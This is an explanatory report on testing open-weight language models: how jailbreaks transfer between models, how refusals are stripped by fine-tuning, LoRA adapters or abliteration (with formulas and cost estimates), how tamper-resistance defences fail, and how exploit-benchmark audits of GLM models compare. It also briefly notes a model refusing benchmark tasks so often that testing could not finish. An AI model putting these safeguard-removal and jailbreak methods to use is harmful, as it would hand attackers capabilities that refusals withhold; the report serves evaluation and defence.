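The DeepSeek V3.2 jailbreak that worked on V4-Pro is an example of jailbreak transfer, in which an attack made for one model succeeds on another. Research on transfer between language models became prominent in 2023, when Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to search automatically for strings of text that made the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The strings often looked like gibberish, and many also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT, whose weights the researchers could not access.

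Later studies have found that transfer is common but unreliable. The survey *SoK* (2026) tested jailbreaks made on four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7, on three others from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The attack that transferred best succeeded about 43 per cent of the time on average. It exploits models' tendency to continue from particular opening words, much as prefilling does. All language models learn to continue text, so it makes sense that such an attack would transfer. *GUARD* (2025) reports success rates of around 75 per cent for role-playing scenarios transferred between models, in the cases involving Llama-based models. The two studies used different requests and graders, so the higher figure does not show that role-playing transfers better.

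Angell and colleagues looked for a way to predict when jailbreaks would transfer between models. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests and sent the 10,329 resulting prompts to 20 open-weight models. Then they measured how similarly each pair of models represents text internally. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model, then divided the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. If the two lists shared 50 prompts every time, the similarity score would be 50/150, or one third.

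The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's average score on one predicted whether it would work on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer by this measure. Some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so a low similarity score doesn't rule it out. The relationship between similarity and transfer was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The study measures transfer by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here describes how well the results on one model rank jailbreaks for the other. An AUROC of 0.9 means that if one jailbreak worked on the second model and another failed, there is a 90 per cent chance that the one that worked had the higher average score on the first model. This is not a success rate, and the value could be 0.9 even if the second model resisted nearly every jailbreak. An attacker would learn which jailbreaks to try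 first, but not how many would succeed.

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have some other cause, such as developers using the same safety data. Angell and colleagues tested this by making models more similar. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, and also trained it on its own earlier refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful ones. The two models' representations became more alike, and jailbreaks built on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. This is good evidence that similarity itself helps jailbreaks transfer, at least between the fairly small models in the experiment. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) links the transfer of added strings like those of Zou and colleagues to features of the models' activations.

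### Transfer from one request to another

A jailbreak that works on a single request is of limited use, because the attacker needs a new one for the next question. One that works on many requests is often called universal. The public DeepSeek jailbreak is close to universal for V4-Pro, since the same text worked in every domain FAR.AI tested. The short opening that worked on Kimi K3.1 Pro is also close to universal. Once somebody publishes such a text, other people can use it without understanding why it works.

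To test whether a jailbreak is universal, testers should develop it on some requests and measure it on others, including requests from a different field. GLM-5.2's refusals were uneven across hacking and biology, which is a reason to report results for each field separately even when the jailbreak is the same.

### Whether attacks built on open weights reach closed models

An attacker can develop a jailbreak in private on a downloaded model and then use it on a closed model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which attacks transferred this way, and in which attacks on large models were first developed on small ones. An open-weight release would therefore put other companies' products at risk, as well as being a risk in itself.

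The imitation experiment suggests that an attacker might make a jailbreak more likely to transfer by first training a model to imitate the target. The imitator learned only from answers to harmless questions, which a closed model gives to any paying customer. But Angell and colleagues used only open-weight models, and the largest they imitated had 27 billion parameters. They did not show that the method works against a leading closed model, which may have filters that the attacker cannot copy or practise against.

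Recent results suggest that whether a jailbreak transfers depends heavily on the closed model. The cover story that worked on GLM-5.3 in 64 per cent of trials failed on Claude. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading closed models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. These figures don't measure transfer directly, but they show that a provider can make its model expensive to jailbreak. A cheap attack copied from an open-weight model is unlikely to succeed where FAR.AI's attacks failed.

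Prefilling faces an additional obstacle on closed models because the attacker has to write the start of the model's answer, and the provider can choose not to allow this. The most dependable attack on open-weight models is therefore often unavailable on closed ones.

### What to conclude about a model nobody has tested

When a developer releases a successor to a model with a known public jailbreak, an outside evaluator can reasonably suspect that the jailbreak still works. It did on DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that is one case, and the developer may have fixed the problem. Testing the jailbreak takes a few minutes, so evaluators have little reason to publish the suspicion as a finding without testing it.

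There is stronger reason to expect prefilling to work, because it produced harmful answers from all 50 models in FAR.AI's study. Many of those models were closely related, so the results are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, and some reasoning models resisted general-purpose openings, so the researchers had to write openings specifically for them. Even so, a developer who claims that a new open-weight model resists prefilling should have to provide evidence, and until then a company planning to use the model would be wise to assume that prefilling works on it.

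Evaluators who have the weights of both models can also measure how similar a new release is to one they have already tested, using only harmless prompts. If the two are very similar, the jailbreaks that were strongest on the older model are the best ones to try first. This would probably apply to a lightly fine-tuned copy of a well-known model.

When a jailbreak fails to transfer, evaluators can't conclude that the model is safe from it, because a different wording might succeed. A resistant model's successors may also be less resistant, since further training can weaken refusals as well as strengthen them. GLM-5.2 did well against public jailbreaks in CAISI's July tests, but a simple cover story got past GLM-5.3's refusals in most of Anthropic's September trials. The two tests differed too much to show that Z.ai's safeguards had become worse, but anyone who relied on the July result to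 judge GLM-5.3 would have been badly misled.

### Why test refusals that anyone can remove

Measuring how well an open-weight model's refusals resist jailbreaks is largely pointless for assessing what a skilled attacker with time and hardware could do, because that attacker can remove the refusals. Evaluators should instead assess this risk by testing a copy of the model without refusals.

A jailbreak test shows the least effort that misuse requires. Changing the weights takes some skill and a powerful machine, unless someone else has already published an altered copy. The public jailbreak for DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 15 minutes and an account on DeepSeek's service. Needing so little effort matters for people who would act on impulse or give up after a few refusals. It also means a developer cannot defend V4-Pro by arguing that only experts could misuse it. If a model resisted every prompt-based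 attack, its refusals might delay unskilled attackers until an altered copy became easy to find and run. That delay may be short, since altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its release, according to Vonk.

Jailbreaks also matter to organizations that use the official weights. A bank might build a customer-service assistant on an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. Customers can type messages to the assistant, but they can't change its weights and normally can't edit its system prompt or write the start of its answers. Of the three attacks on DeepSeek V4-Pro, they could carry out only the public jailbreak the way FAR.AI did. The bank would want to know about that jailbreak before launch, when it could still add a filter or choose another model. It should then repeat the test on the finished assistant, because the bank's system prompt and filters could change the result.

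An organization's model may also be attacked by people who aren't its users. If the bank's assistant reads incoming email, an outsider could try to hijack it by putting instructions in a message. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models. A criminal retraining a separate copy of GLM-5.2 would not affect this risk, because the bank would still be running its own copy.

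## Removing the safeguards by changing the weights

Jailbreak tests measure a model as its developer released it, but anyone who has the weights can change the model before using it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI criticized earlier open-weight releases because their developers had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That refusal rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from an altered copy.

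The most important safety test for an open-weight model uses an altered copy that no longer refuses requests. If that copy can't help an attacker do serious harm, it hardly matters how easily someone could jailbreak the original. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) call such a copy the model's "evil twin" and want risk assessments to assume that a model will help with any request as well as it can.

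### Three ways to remove refusals

The most direct method is fine-tuning. An attacker pairs harmful requests with answers that comply, then trains the model on the pairs. Each training step changes the weights slightly, making the model more likely to comply. Few examples are enough because the model usually learned the relevant facts before its developer taught it to refuse.

Adjusting every weight takes much more memory than running the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the cost by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. Models store most of their weights in large grids, or matrices. If W is a matrix with d rows and d columns, the altered matrix is

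W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is much smaller than d. Training changes only A and B. If d were 8,000 and r were 10, W would contain 64 million weights, while A and B together would contain 160,000, or a quarter of 1 per cent as many. An adapter is also a small file, which makes it easy to share.

Abliteration removes refusals without training. It relies on a discovery by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They recorded the activations of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, as the models processed harmful and harmless instructions. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. Erasing this direction largely stopped the models from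 refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga.

Let x be the list of activations at one point in the model, and r̂ the refusal direction, scaled to have length 1. The product r̂ᵀx measures how much of x lies along that direction. Subtracting this part gives

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Suppose x had only two numbers, (5, 10), and r̂ were (0.6, 0.8). Then r̂ᵀx would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) from x would leave (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along r̂. In real models, x and r̂ each have thousands of numbers, so erasing one direction leaves nearly everything else unchanged.

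Arditi and colleagues showed that the same subtraction can be built permanently into the weights:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

They apply this to every matrix whose output feeds into x, so the model can no longer produce activations along the refusal direction. The edited model then runs like any other. The method requires harmful requests but no harmful answers. They estimate that the computation costs under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

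The edit did little damage to the models' abilities. After it, the largest model from each of five families scored within 1.5 points of its original score on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores on a truthfulness test fell by 1 to 3.5 points. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

### Checking the altered copy

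An altered copy may still refuse some requests. Later research has found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. It also describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a different direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, and reports that parts of the refusal mechanism survive when researchers erase a direction.

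If an evaluator removes one refusal direction from a copy of the model and the copy still refuses questions about a field such as toxins, the evaluator could mistake those refusals for a lack of knowledge. The evaluator should therefore count refusals separately in each field before measuring the copy's ability there.

A default setting can also hide the effect of the edit. Llama 2 came with a system prompt containing safety guidelines. The abliterated 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 4.4 per cent of test requests with that prompt and 62.9 per cent without it. The second figure is the relevant one because an attacker can leave the prompt out.

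Evaluators can also make the opposite error and mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues, working with FAR.AI, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model. They put the same jailbreak phrase in the training examples and in the later requests. The model had refused almost everything before the fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored over 80 per cent for harmfulness, a measure of how specific and convincing its answers were.

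Another version scored over 93 per cent and refused only 1.7 per cent of requests. When the researchers read its answers, they found it had stopped reasoning altogether and its answers had become much worse. The automatic grader had given the higher score to the version that would have been less useful to an attacker.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack only if the altered model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning falls by no more than 10 per cent. Without that limit, some models appeared very harmful but had lost much of the ability they would need to help anyone.

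### Restoring answers and adding skill

Removing refusals gives an attacker access to capabilities the model already has. Further training in biology or hacking may also add new ones. An evaluator can measure these effects separately by making two altered copies, as in the table below.

| Version | How to test it | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | Send harmful requests, and harmless questions that need similar knowledge. | How often it refuses, and how much it knows |
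| Copy with refusals removed | Repeat both tests. | How much the refusals withheld, provided the knowledge score stays about the same |
| Copy with refusals removed and further training in the field | Set new tasks, unlike those used in training, and compare its results with those of the copy above. | How much skill the training added |

An evaluator who compared only the released model with the fully trained copy might conclude that the training added knowledge the released model already had. That mistake would make the attack look harder than it is, since anyone can remove refusals with few resources.

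Arditi and colleagues' edit to remove refusals cost under $5, while OpenAI modelled an attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing to add skill. That is at least 200,000 times as much, although the two studies used different models and methods. A lone attacker can remove refusals, or download a copy from someone who has. Adding expert skill also requires good training material and people who know how to use it. A claim that the model is safe from an attacker who only removes refusals is therefore much cheaper to test, but it doesn't cover one who adds skill.

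### How the gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Measuring this directly would require realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore estimate dangerous capability by multiplying two simpler measures:

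effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects that the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it complies with. If a model gets 80 per cent of the questions right but complies with only 5 per cent of the requests, its score is 0.80 × 0.05, or 0.04. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 90 per cent, its score rises to 0.72, so the safety gap is 0.68.

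The study covered Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. It tested abliteration, fine-tuning on harmful examples, and fine-tuning on harmless examples, which can weaken refusals by accident. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous biology requests, and the altered ones with up to 95 per cent. Accuracy rose with model size from about 55 to 85 per cent, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it.

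The gap grew with size because the larger models contained more knowledge that refusals had kept out of their answers. The original models' scores stayed below 0.05 at nearly every size. Someone who tested only these models would have seen almost no increase in risk between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters.

The estimate is rough, especially for small models. A model that always complied but guessed every answer would still score about 0.25, because it would be right about a quarter of the time. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the biology questions in the same benchmark, only about nine points below the smallest Llama model. The estimate therefore probably overstates how dangerous the small models are. If so, the true gap grows more steeply, in proportion, than the published one.

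The product may also overstate the danger of large models if they answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although the loss was smaller in larger models. Abliterated models answered about as well as the originals. This difference did not show up in the multiple-choice scores, so evaluators should also ask altered models for written answers.

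### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested both effects before it released gpt-oss. It imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget who could not build a comparable model from scratch. It first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general scientific ability.

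OpenAI then trained one version in biology, with a web browser, and another in hacking, with a web browser and a command line. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions so that the hacking version couldn't look them up.

In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below the threshold, but did not run a trial with beginners. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and did worse on the others. In external tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two performed about equally.

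OpenAI's conclusion that the altered model was below "High" depends on its earlier judgement of o3. If that judgement was wrong, comparing the two models would not reveal the error. The test results also varied somewhat by chance, and most of the tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks.

Even so, the released version's scores would have been misleading. The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered model exceeded the experts' score of about 20 per cent. The altered model remained below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

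Training in hacking made little difference. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level practice challenges, but the change was within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so refusals had not lowered its scores. Gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon on promising approaches.

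OpenAI also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. That many attempts might be feasible on a private copy of some software, but hardly on a live system.

OpenAI did not give rival open-weight models the same training or tools as gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. Gpt-oss's small advantage over them in biology may therefore be even smaller than it appears.

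OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company asked outsiders to review this work instead of repeating it. The experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organizations outside the major laboratories have, so a weaker attempt by outsiders would probably have revealed little about the worst case. Over several weeks, OpenAI gave the reviewers records of test runs and details of its training method. It changed the final training process in response to their recommendations, and published which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

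A review was a reasonable use of the outsiders' time, since they could point out a weak training method before OpenAI finished using it. But reviewers can't learn the results of an experiment nobody ran. The argument about cost also applies less to biology than to hacking, because OpenAI attributed most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. An outsider could do both for far less than $1 million. This might reproduce much of the experiment's most worrying result, though not the whole experiment.

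### Training models to resist changes

Some researchers try to make refusals harder to remove. One method, called TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks while the model is still in training. If θ stands for the weights and a(θ) for the weights after attack a, TAR adjusts θ to reduce

the average, over the simulated attacks, of L(a(θ))

where L is a measure of how harmful the attacked model's answers are. In effect, TAR looks for weights from which an attacker can't easily reach a harmful model.

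Another method, SEAM, is designed to make an attack ruin the model. Each training step makes the changes to the weights that are calculated to most improve the model's answers. SEAM sets the weights so that the changes that improve harmful answers are roughly opposite to those that improve harmless ones. Training the model to be harmful should therefore also make it worse at everything else.

Early defences did not hold up well when other researchers attacked them. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Qi and colleagues (2024) showed that small changes to the attacker's training settings could defeat supposedly resistant models. According to O'Brien and colleagues, that work and a study by Che and colleagues (2025) found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable on unrelated subjects. Casper and colleagues report that the inventors of defences often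 claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best result a separate team has confirmed is resistance to only several hundred training steps.

Developers test their defences against the attacks they had in mind. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried attacks that involve no training. On one set of harmful requests, a model protected by SEAM answered none when asked directly and 96 per cent after abliteration. For a model protected by TAR, the share rose from 4 to 62 per cent. The defences were designed to block further training, but they left much of the harmful knowledge in place.

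The 96 per cent figure is an upper estimate, because the researchers created up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any of them answered it. When they chose one version in advance using other requests, it answered 84 per cent. On a different set of requests, one version chosen this way answered only 8 per cent, but five versions together answered 90 per cent. The results for TAR are less certain, because the paper gives success rates of both 33 and 77 per cent for what it describes as the same attack on the same set of requests.

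Kuo and colleagues also designed a defence against abliteration, but it reduced the success of these attacks by only 10 to 20 per cent.

Hossain and colleagues ran a broader test of 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 configurations of each kind. On every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning combined with a jailbreak, the approach Murphy and colleagues had used, was usually the most effective. Most of the models had no more than 8 billion parameters, but some had 32 or 70 billion.

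A developer who claims that a model resists tampering should expect outsiders to try several kinds of attack. If evaluators try only fine-tuning, they could approve a model whose refusals someone can remove in minutes by abliteration.

Tampering is also useful when no one claims that a model resists it. Che and colleagues proposed using it to draw out knowledge that prompting misses. O'Brien and colleagues used one of Che and colleagues' attacks, which disturbs the activations while the model processes a question and leaves the weights unchanged. Evaluators who can't afford to retrain a large model could try this attack first.

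### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training data. A milder version used a second AI model to decide which flagged documents to keep in the last stage of training. The filtered models showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

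The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models by training them on about 300 million tokens of biology text for up to 10,000 steps. They still had much less of it than the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring back the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations when a harmful topic comes up.

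However, the filtered models answered well when the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with documents in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find a document can read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. Casper and colleagues leave open how much gaps in a model's knowledge matter once it can search, because human experts are better than beginners at finding answers online and the same may be true of models. An evaluator should therefore test a filtered model with and without a search tool.

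The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. If each rents for about $4 an hour, the attack would cost less than $150. The models resisted more training than researchers had previously tried against such defences, but a serious attacker could afford much more. The models were also small and answered only short questions, so the experiment can't show whether filtering would stop a much larger model from helping with a long project.

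OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI compared the model with its own o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. With refusals removed from both, OpenAI expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but the two performed about equally. This may be partly because OpenAI only thinned out its biology data, while O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything they flagged.

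Filtering may be harder to apply to hacking, because the same knowledge helps people write secure software. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Outsiders usually can't compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without filtering, so a low biology score after tampering doesn't prove that filtering worked. But the low score matters more than its cause for a safety claim about what the model can do.

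### Getting an altered copy from the developer

A developer can save outsiders the work by making an altered copy for them. The Swiss universities and supercomputing centre behind Apertus did this for version 1.5 in October 2026. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team made an abliterated version of each release candidate, tested it themselves and gave outside evaluators access to it, to learn how useful the model would be to an attacker without its refusals.

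Their other results suggest they were right to ask. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model gave harmful answers to 1.3 per cent of direct requests but to 31.5 per cent of requests that used human-written jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main protection against malicious use of Apertus is its limited ability, not its refusals. They did not publish their criteria for the manual tests because these could help attackers, but they offer a review report on request. The technical report therefore shows that the team tested the right kind of model, but readers can't judge from it alone how well the model did.

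CAISI did not test such a copy of GLM-5.2. That model is far larger than either Apertus model, but CAISI already had it running. Abliteration mainly requires running the model and recording its activations, so the computing requirements alone probably didn't prevent CAISI from making a copy. Anthropic's researchers later edited the weights of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

### Who can afford to test the largest models

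Storing Amazon's 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter would take 28 processors with 80 GB of memory each. A common way of training every weight uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also stores the latest adjustments and a record of earlier ones. That comes to 17.6 TB, or 220 processors. The table below gives rough minimum costs, assuming each processor rents for $3 an hour.

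| Method | Processors | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Running or abliterating the model | 28 | $2,000 |
| Training an adapter | Somewhat more than 28 | Somewhat more than $2,000 |
| Fine-tuning every weight | 220 | $16,000 |

These figures leave out salaries, failed runs, training data and the sometimes considerable memory needed for the text the model is processing. A month of full fine-tuning would cost about $480,000 for the processors alone, and an attempt to match OpenAI's work might need several such runs. Compressing the weights would reduce the cost of the first two methods but could make the model less capable.

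Software is another obstacle. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight H100 processors. They had to write separate software to fine-tune a compressed version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama, and they could not abliterate that model at all. They expected that support for compressed models would let users work with models of more than a trillion parameters. Until such tools exist for a new model, evaluators need engineers who can write them.

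A university with a modest grant could probably pay for abliteration and perhaps for training an adapter, if it had the engineers. Testing the edited model might cost more than editing it, because long hacking tasks use so many tokens. Well-funded government institutes and rival laboratories could train every weight. Few other outsiders could repeat the kind of work OpenAI did on gpt-oss with a model ten times as large.

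Evaluators with less money can use a refusal-free copy that someone else has published, after checking that it is still as capable as the original. They could also test a smaller model from the same family, but Dombrowski and colleagues' results suggest that this would understate the danger of the larger one. An altered copy from the developer would be better than either, if outsiders could check that it came from the released weights.

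Outsiders with a good engineer and a few thousand dollars' worth of computing may be able to test how much a trillion-parameter model would help a beginner who downloads a copy with its refusals removed. They can't infer from that result what a government could achieve by spending millions on further training.

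## Comparing audits of the same model

Few outsiders can afford every test a large model needs, so they have to build on one another's results, which often differ. Someone who reads two audits of the same weights has to work out whether the testers measured different things, one of them made a mistake, or the results differ by chance.

### Three ways to check a result

An evaluator can repeat a test with the original weights, harness, prompts and grader. A similar score suggests that the first result was not a fluke or a clerical error, but it can't reveal a fault in those materials. Anyone who repeated the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 with the same faulty harness settings would probably have got another very low, incorrect score.

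In an independent rerun, a second team asks the same question but sets up its own materials. CAISI did this when it rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. If two harnesses written by different people give similar scores, a fault in either is less likely.

A third check is whether a different method leads to the same conclusion. ExploitBench uses known flaws, and the Japanese institute cautions that a model may have seen analyses, fixes or exploits for them in training. Every rerun of ExploitBench has this weakness, however good the harness. A test with other tasks may have its own weaknesses, but they are unlikely to be the same.

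### How closely the GLM-5.3 scores agree

ExploitBench awards up to 16 points, called flags, for each of its 41 browser flaws. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) lists the flags in five tiers: two for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the fault, four for manipulating memory inside V8's sandbox (a barrier meant to contain the damage), five for learning about or manipulating memory outside the sandbox, and two for taking control of what the program runs.

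Three organizations have published an average for GLM-5.3. The Z.ai figure comes from the *GLM-5.3* page, and 日本時事新聞 reports the other two.

| Evaluator | Average out of 16 | As a percentage | How attempts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 8.70 | 54.4% | Flags combined across three "revisions" |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 8.34 | 52.1% | One attempt at each flaw |
| CAISI | About 9.8 | About 61% | Best of three attempts at each flaw |

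The difference in attempts could explain the whole gap between CAISI and the Japanese institute. Suppose each attempt at a flaw is equally likely to score 6 or 10. One attempt averages 8. The best of three is 6 only if all three attempts score 6, which has a probability of 1/8, so it averages

(1/8 × 6) + (7/8 × 10) = 9.5

That is a gain of 1.5 points, about the same as the real gap. CAISI could check this by publishing the average of its three attempts as well as the best.

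Z.ai's score is harder to compare with the others because its page doesn't define "revision". If a revision is a separate attempt, Z.ai's rule is more generous than CAISI's, since it would count both a flag earned in the first attempt and a different one earned in the second. Z.ai would then have elicited weaker performance from its own model than CAISI did, despite the easier rule. If a revision is a later version of the exploit within one attempt, Z.ai's score should be compared with the Japanese one, which it nearly matches.

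Scoring rules may also differ. The Japanese institute gives all 16 points to an exploit that achieves arbitrary code execution. CAISI's score is the percentage of available flags captured, according to its report on GLM-5.2. The same exploit could score lower under CAISI's rule if the model never demonstrated some of the lesser capabilities.

These uncertainties matter little for the broad finding, because all three scores are at least twice any published score for GLM-5.2. Irregular used simulated network attacks instead of browser flaws and also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model it had tested. Because Irregular reached the same conclusion by a different method, its result deserves more weight than a fourth ExploitBench score would.

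### Why an average can make two models look alike

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compare GLM-5.3 with their company's Claude Mythos Preview because both are strong at building complete exploits without human help. The similarity between the two models depends on the measure.

Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 have similar average scores. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent, 5 points above the Japanese result for GLM-5.3. But Lee and Brumley (2026) found in *ExploitBench* that Mythos Preview took control of the program on 18 of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.3 did so on 8 in the Japanese test.

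GLM-5.3 earned about 342 points in that test (8.34 × 41). Seven exploits that achieved arbitrary code execution accounted for 112 of those points, so about two-thirds came from lesser results. A model can score 9 out of 16 on a flaw without getting past the sandbox. Evaluators who care about complete attacks should therefore compare how many flaws reached each tier. But the counts of 8 and 18 come from different harnesses, and perhaps different numbers of attempts, so they show the gap only roughly.

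The Japanese institute's comparison may also overstate GLM-5.3's lead over Claude Opus 4.8. The institute gave Opus 4.8 the same average, 5.22 points, before and after it corrected its settings for the GLM models, so it seems to have reused the earlier result. Opus 4.8 might have scored higher with the new settings. CAISI gave it 38.1 per cent, equivalent to about 6.1 points, which is still well below GLM-5.3's 8.34.

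### What the GLM-5.2 scores establish

There are more published scores for the older GLM-5.2, all from 2026.

| Source | Score | What is known about the run |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | 21.4% ± 0.9 | Rebuilt in Inspect, with AutoNudge on |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24% | Part of the Kimi K3 assessment |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, early October | 17.5% | One attempt, original settings |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, late October | 21.0% | One attempt, corrected settings |
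| Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 | 24.4% | Origin not stated |

Japan's corrected score is within half a point of CAISI's first score. But their scores for Claude Opus 4.8 were 5.5 points apart, so the two teams probably didn't run equivalent tests. CAISI also used AutoNudge, a feature that reminds a model to grade its progress and keep working when it stalls or tries to give up. A similar reminder might have improved GLM-5.3's first run in Japan, when the model rarely called the grading tool.

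The rise from 21.4 to 24 per cent is unexplained. If the second score has the same standard error as the first, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 points, and the rise is about twice that. Chance could barely account for a rise that large. A change in the set-up is at least as likely, but UK AISI and CAISI describe no such change.

Z.ai's 24.4 per cent may be the same measurement as the later score, rather than independent confirmation of it. The page describes how Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench but doesn't mention running GLM-5.2. The page's score for Kimi K3, 32.2 per cent, also rounds to the figure that UK AISI and CAISI had published. Z.ai may have copied both scores from the institutes' results, and if so, treating them as independent evidence would count the same test twice.

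The best evidence on GLM-5.2 comes from comparing it with other models on different tasks. CAISI combined results from several hacking benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, and concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 on 70 of its own hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.6. The two organizations work together and might miss some of the same problems, but an error in one benchmark is unlikely to explain both findings.

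### SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays the results from a TechCrunch report. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks and refused none of them. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark.

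Those refusals show what an ordinary customer could get from Opus 4.7, but an unfinished benchmark can't show how good the model is at hacking.

SaferAI and CAISI seem to contradict each other on refusals, since GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of CAISI's exploit-writing tasks, which stated no malicious purpose. The most likely explanation is that the two organizations worded their requests differently, though nobody can confirm this without comparing the prompts.

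Refusal results are harder to compare than ExploitBench scores, partly because graders usually have to judge whether an answer is harmful. ExploitBench tests whether an exploit works by running it several times with the program's memory arranged differently, so code that relies on a lucky guess about an address fails.

### What the early DeepSeek R1 audits measured

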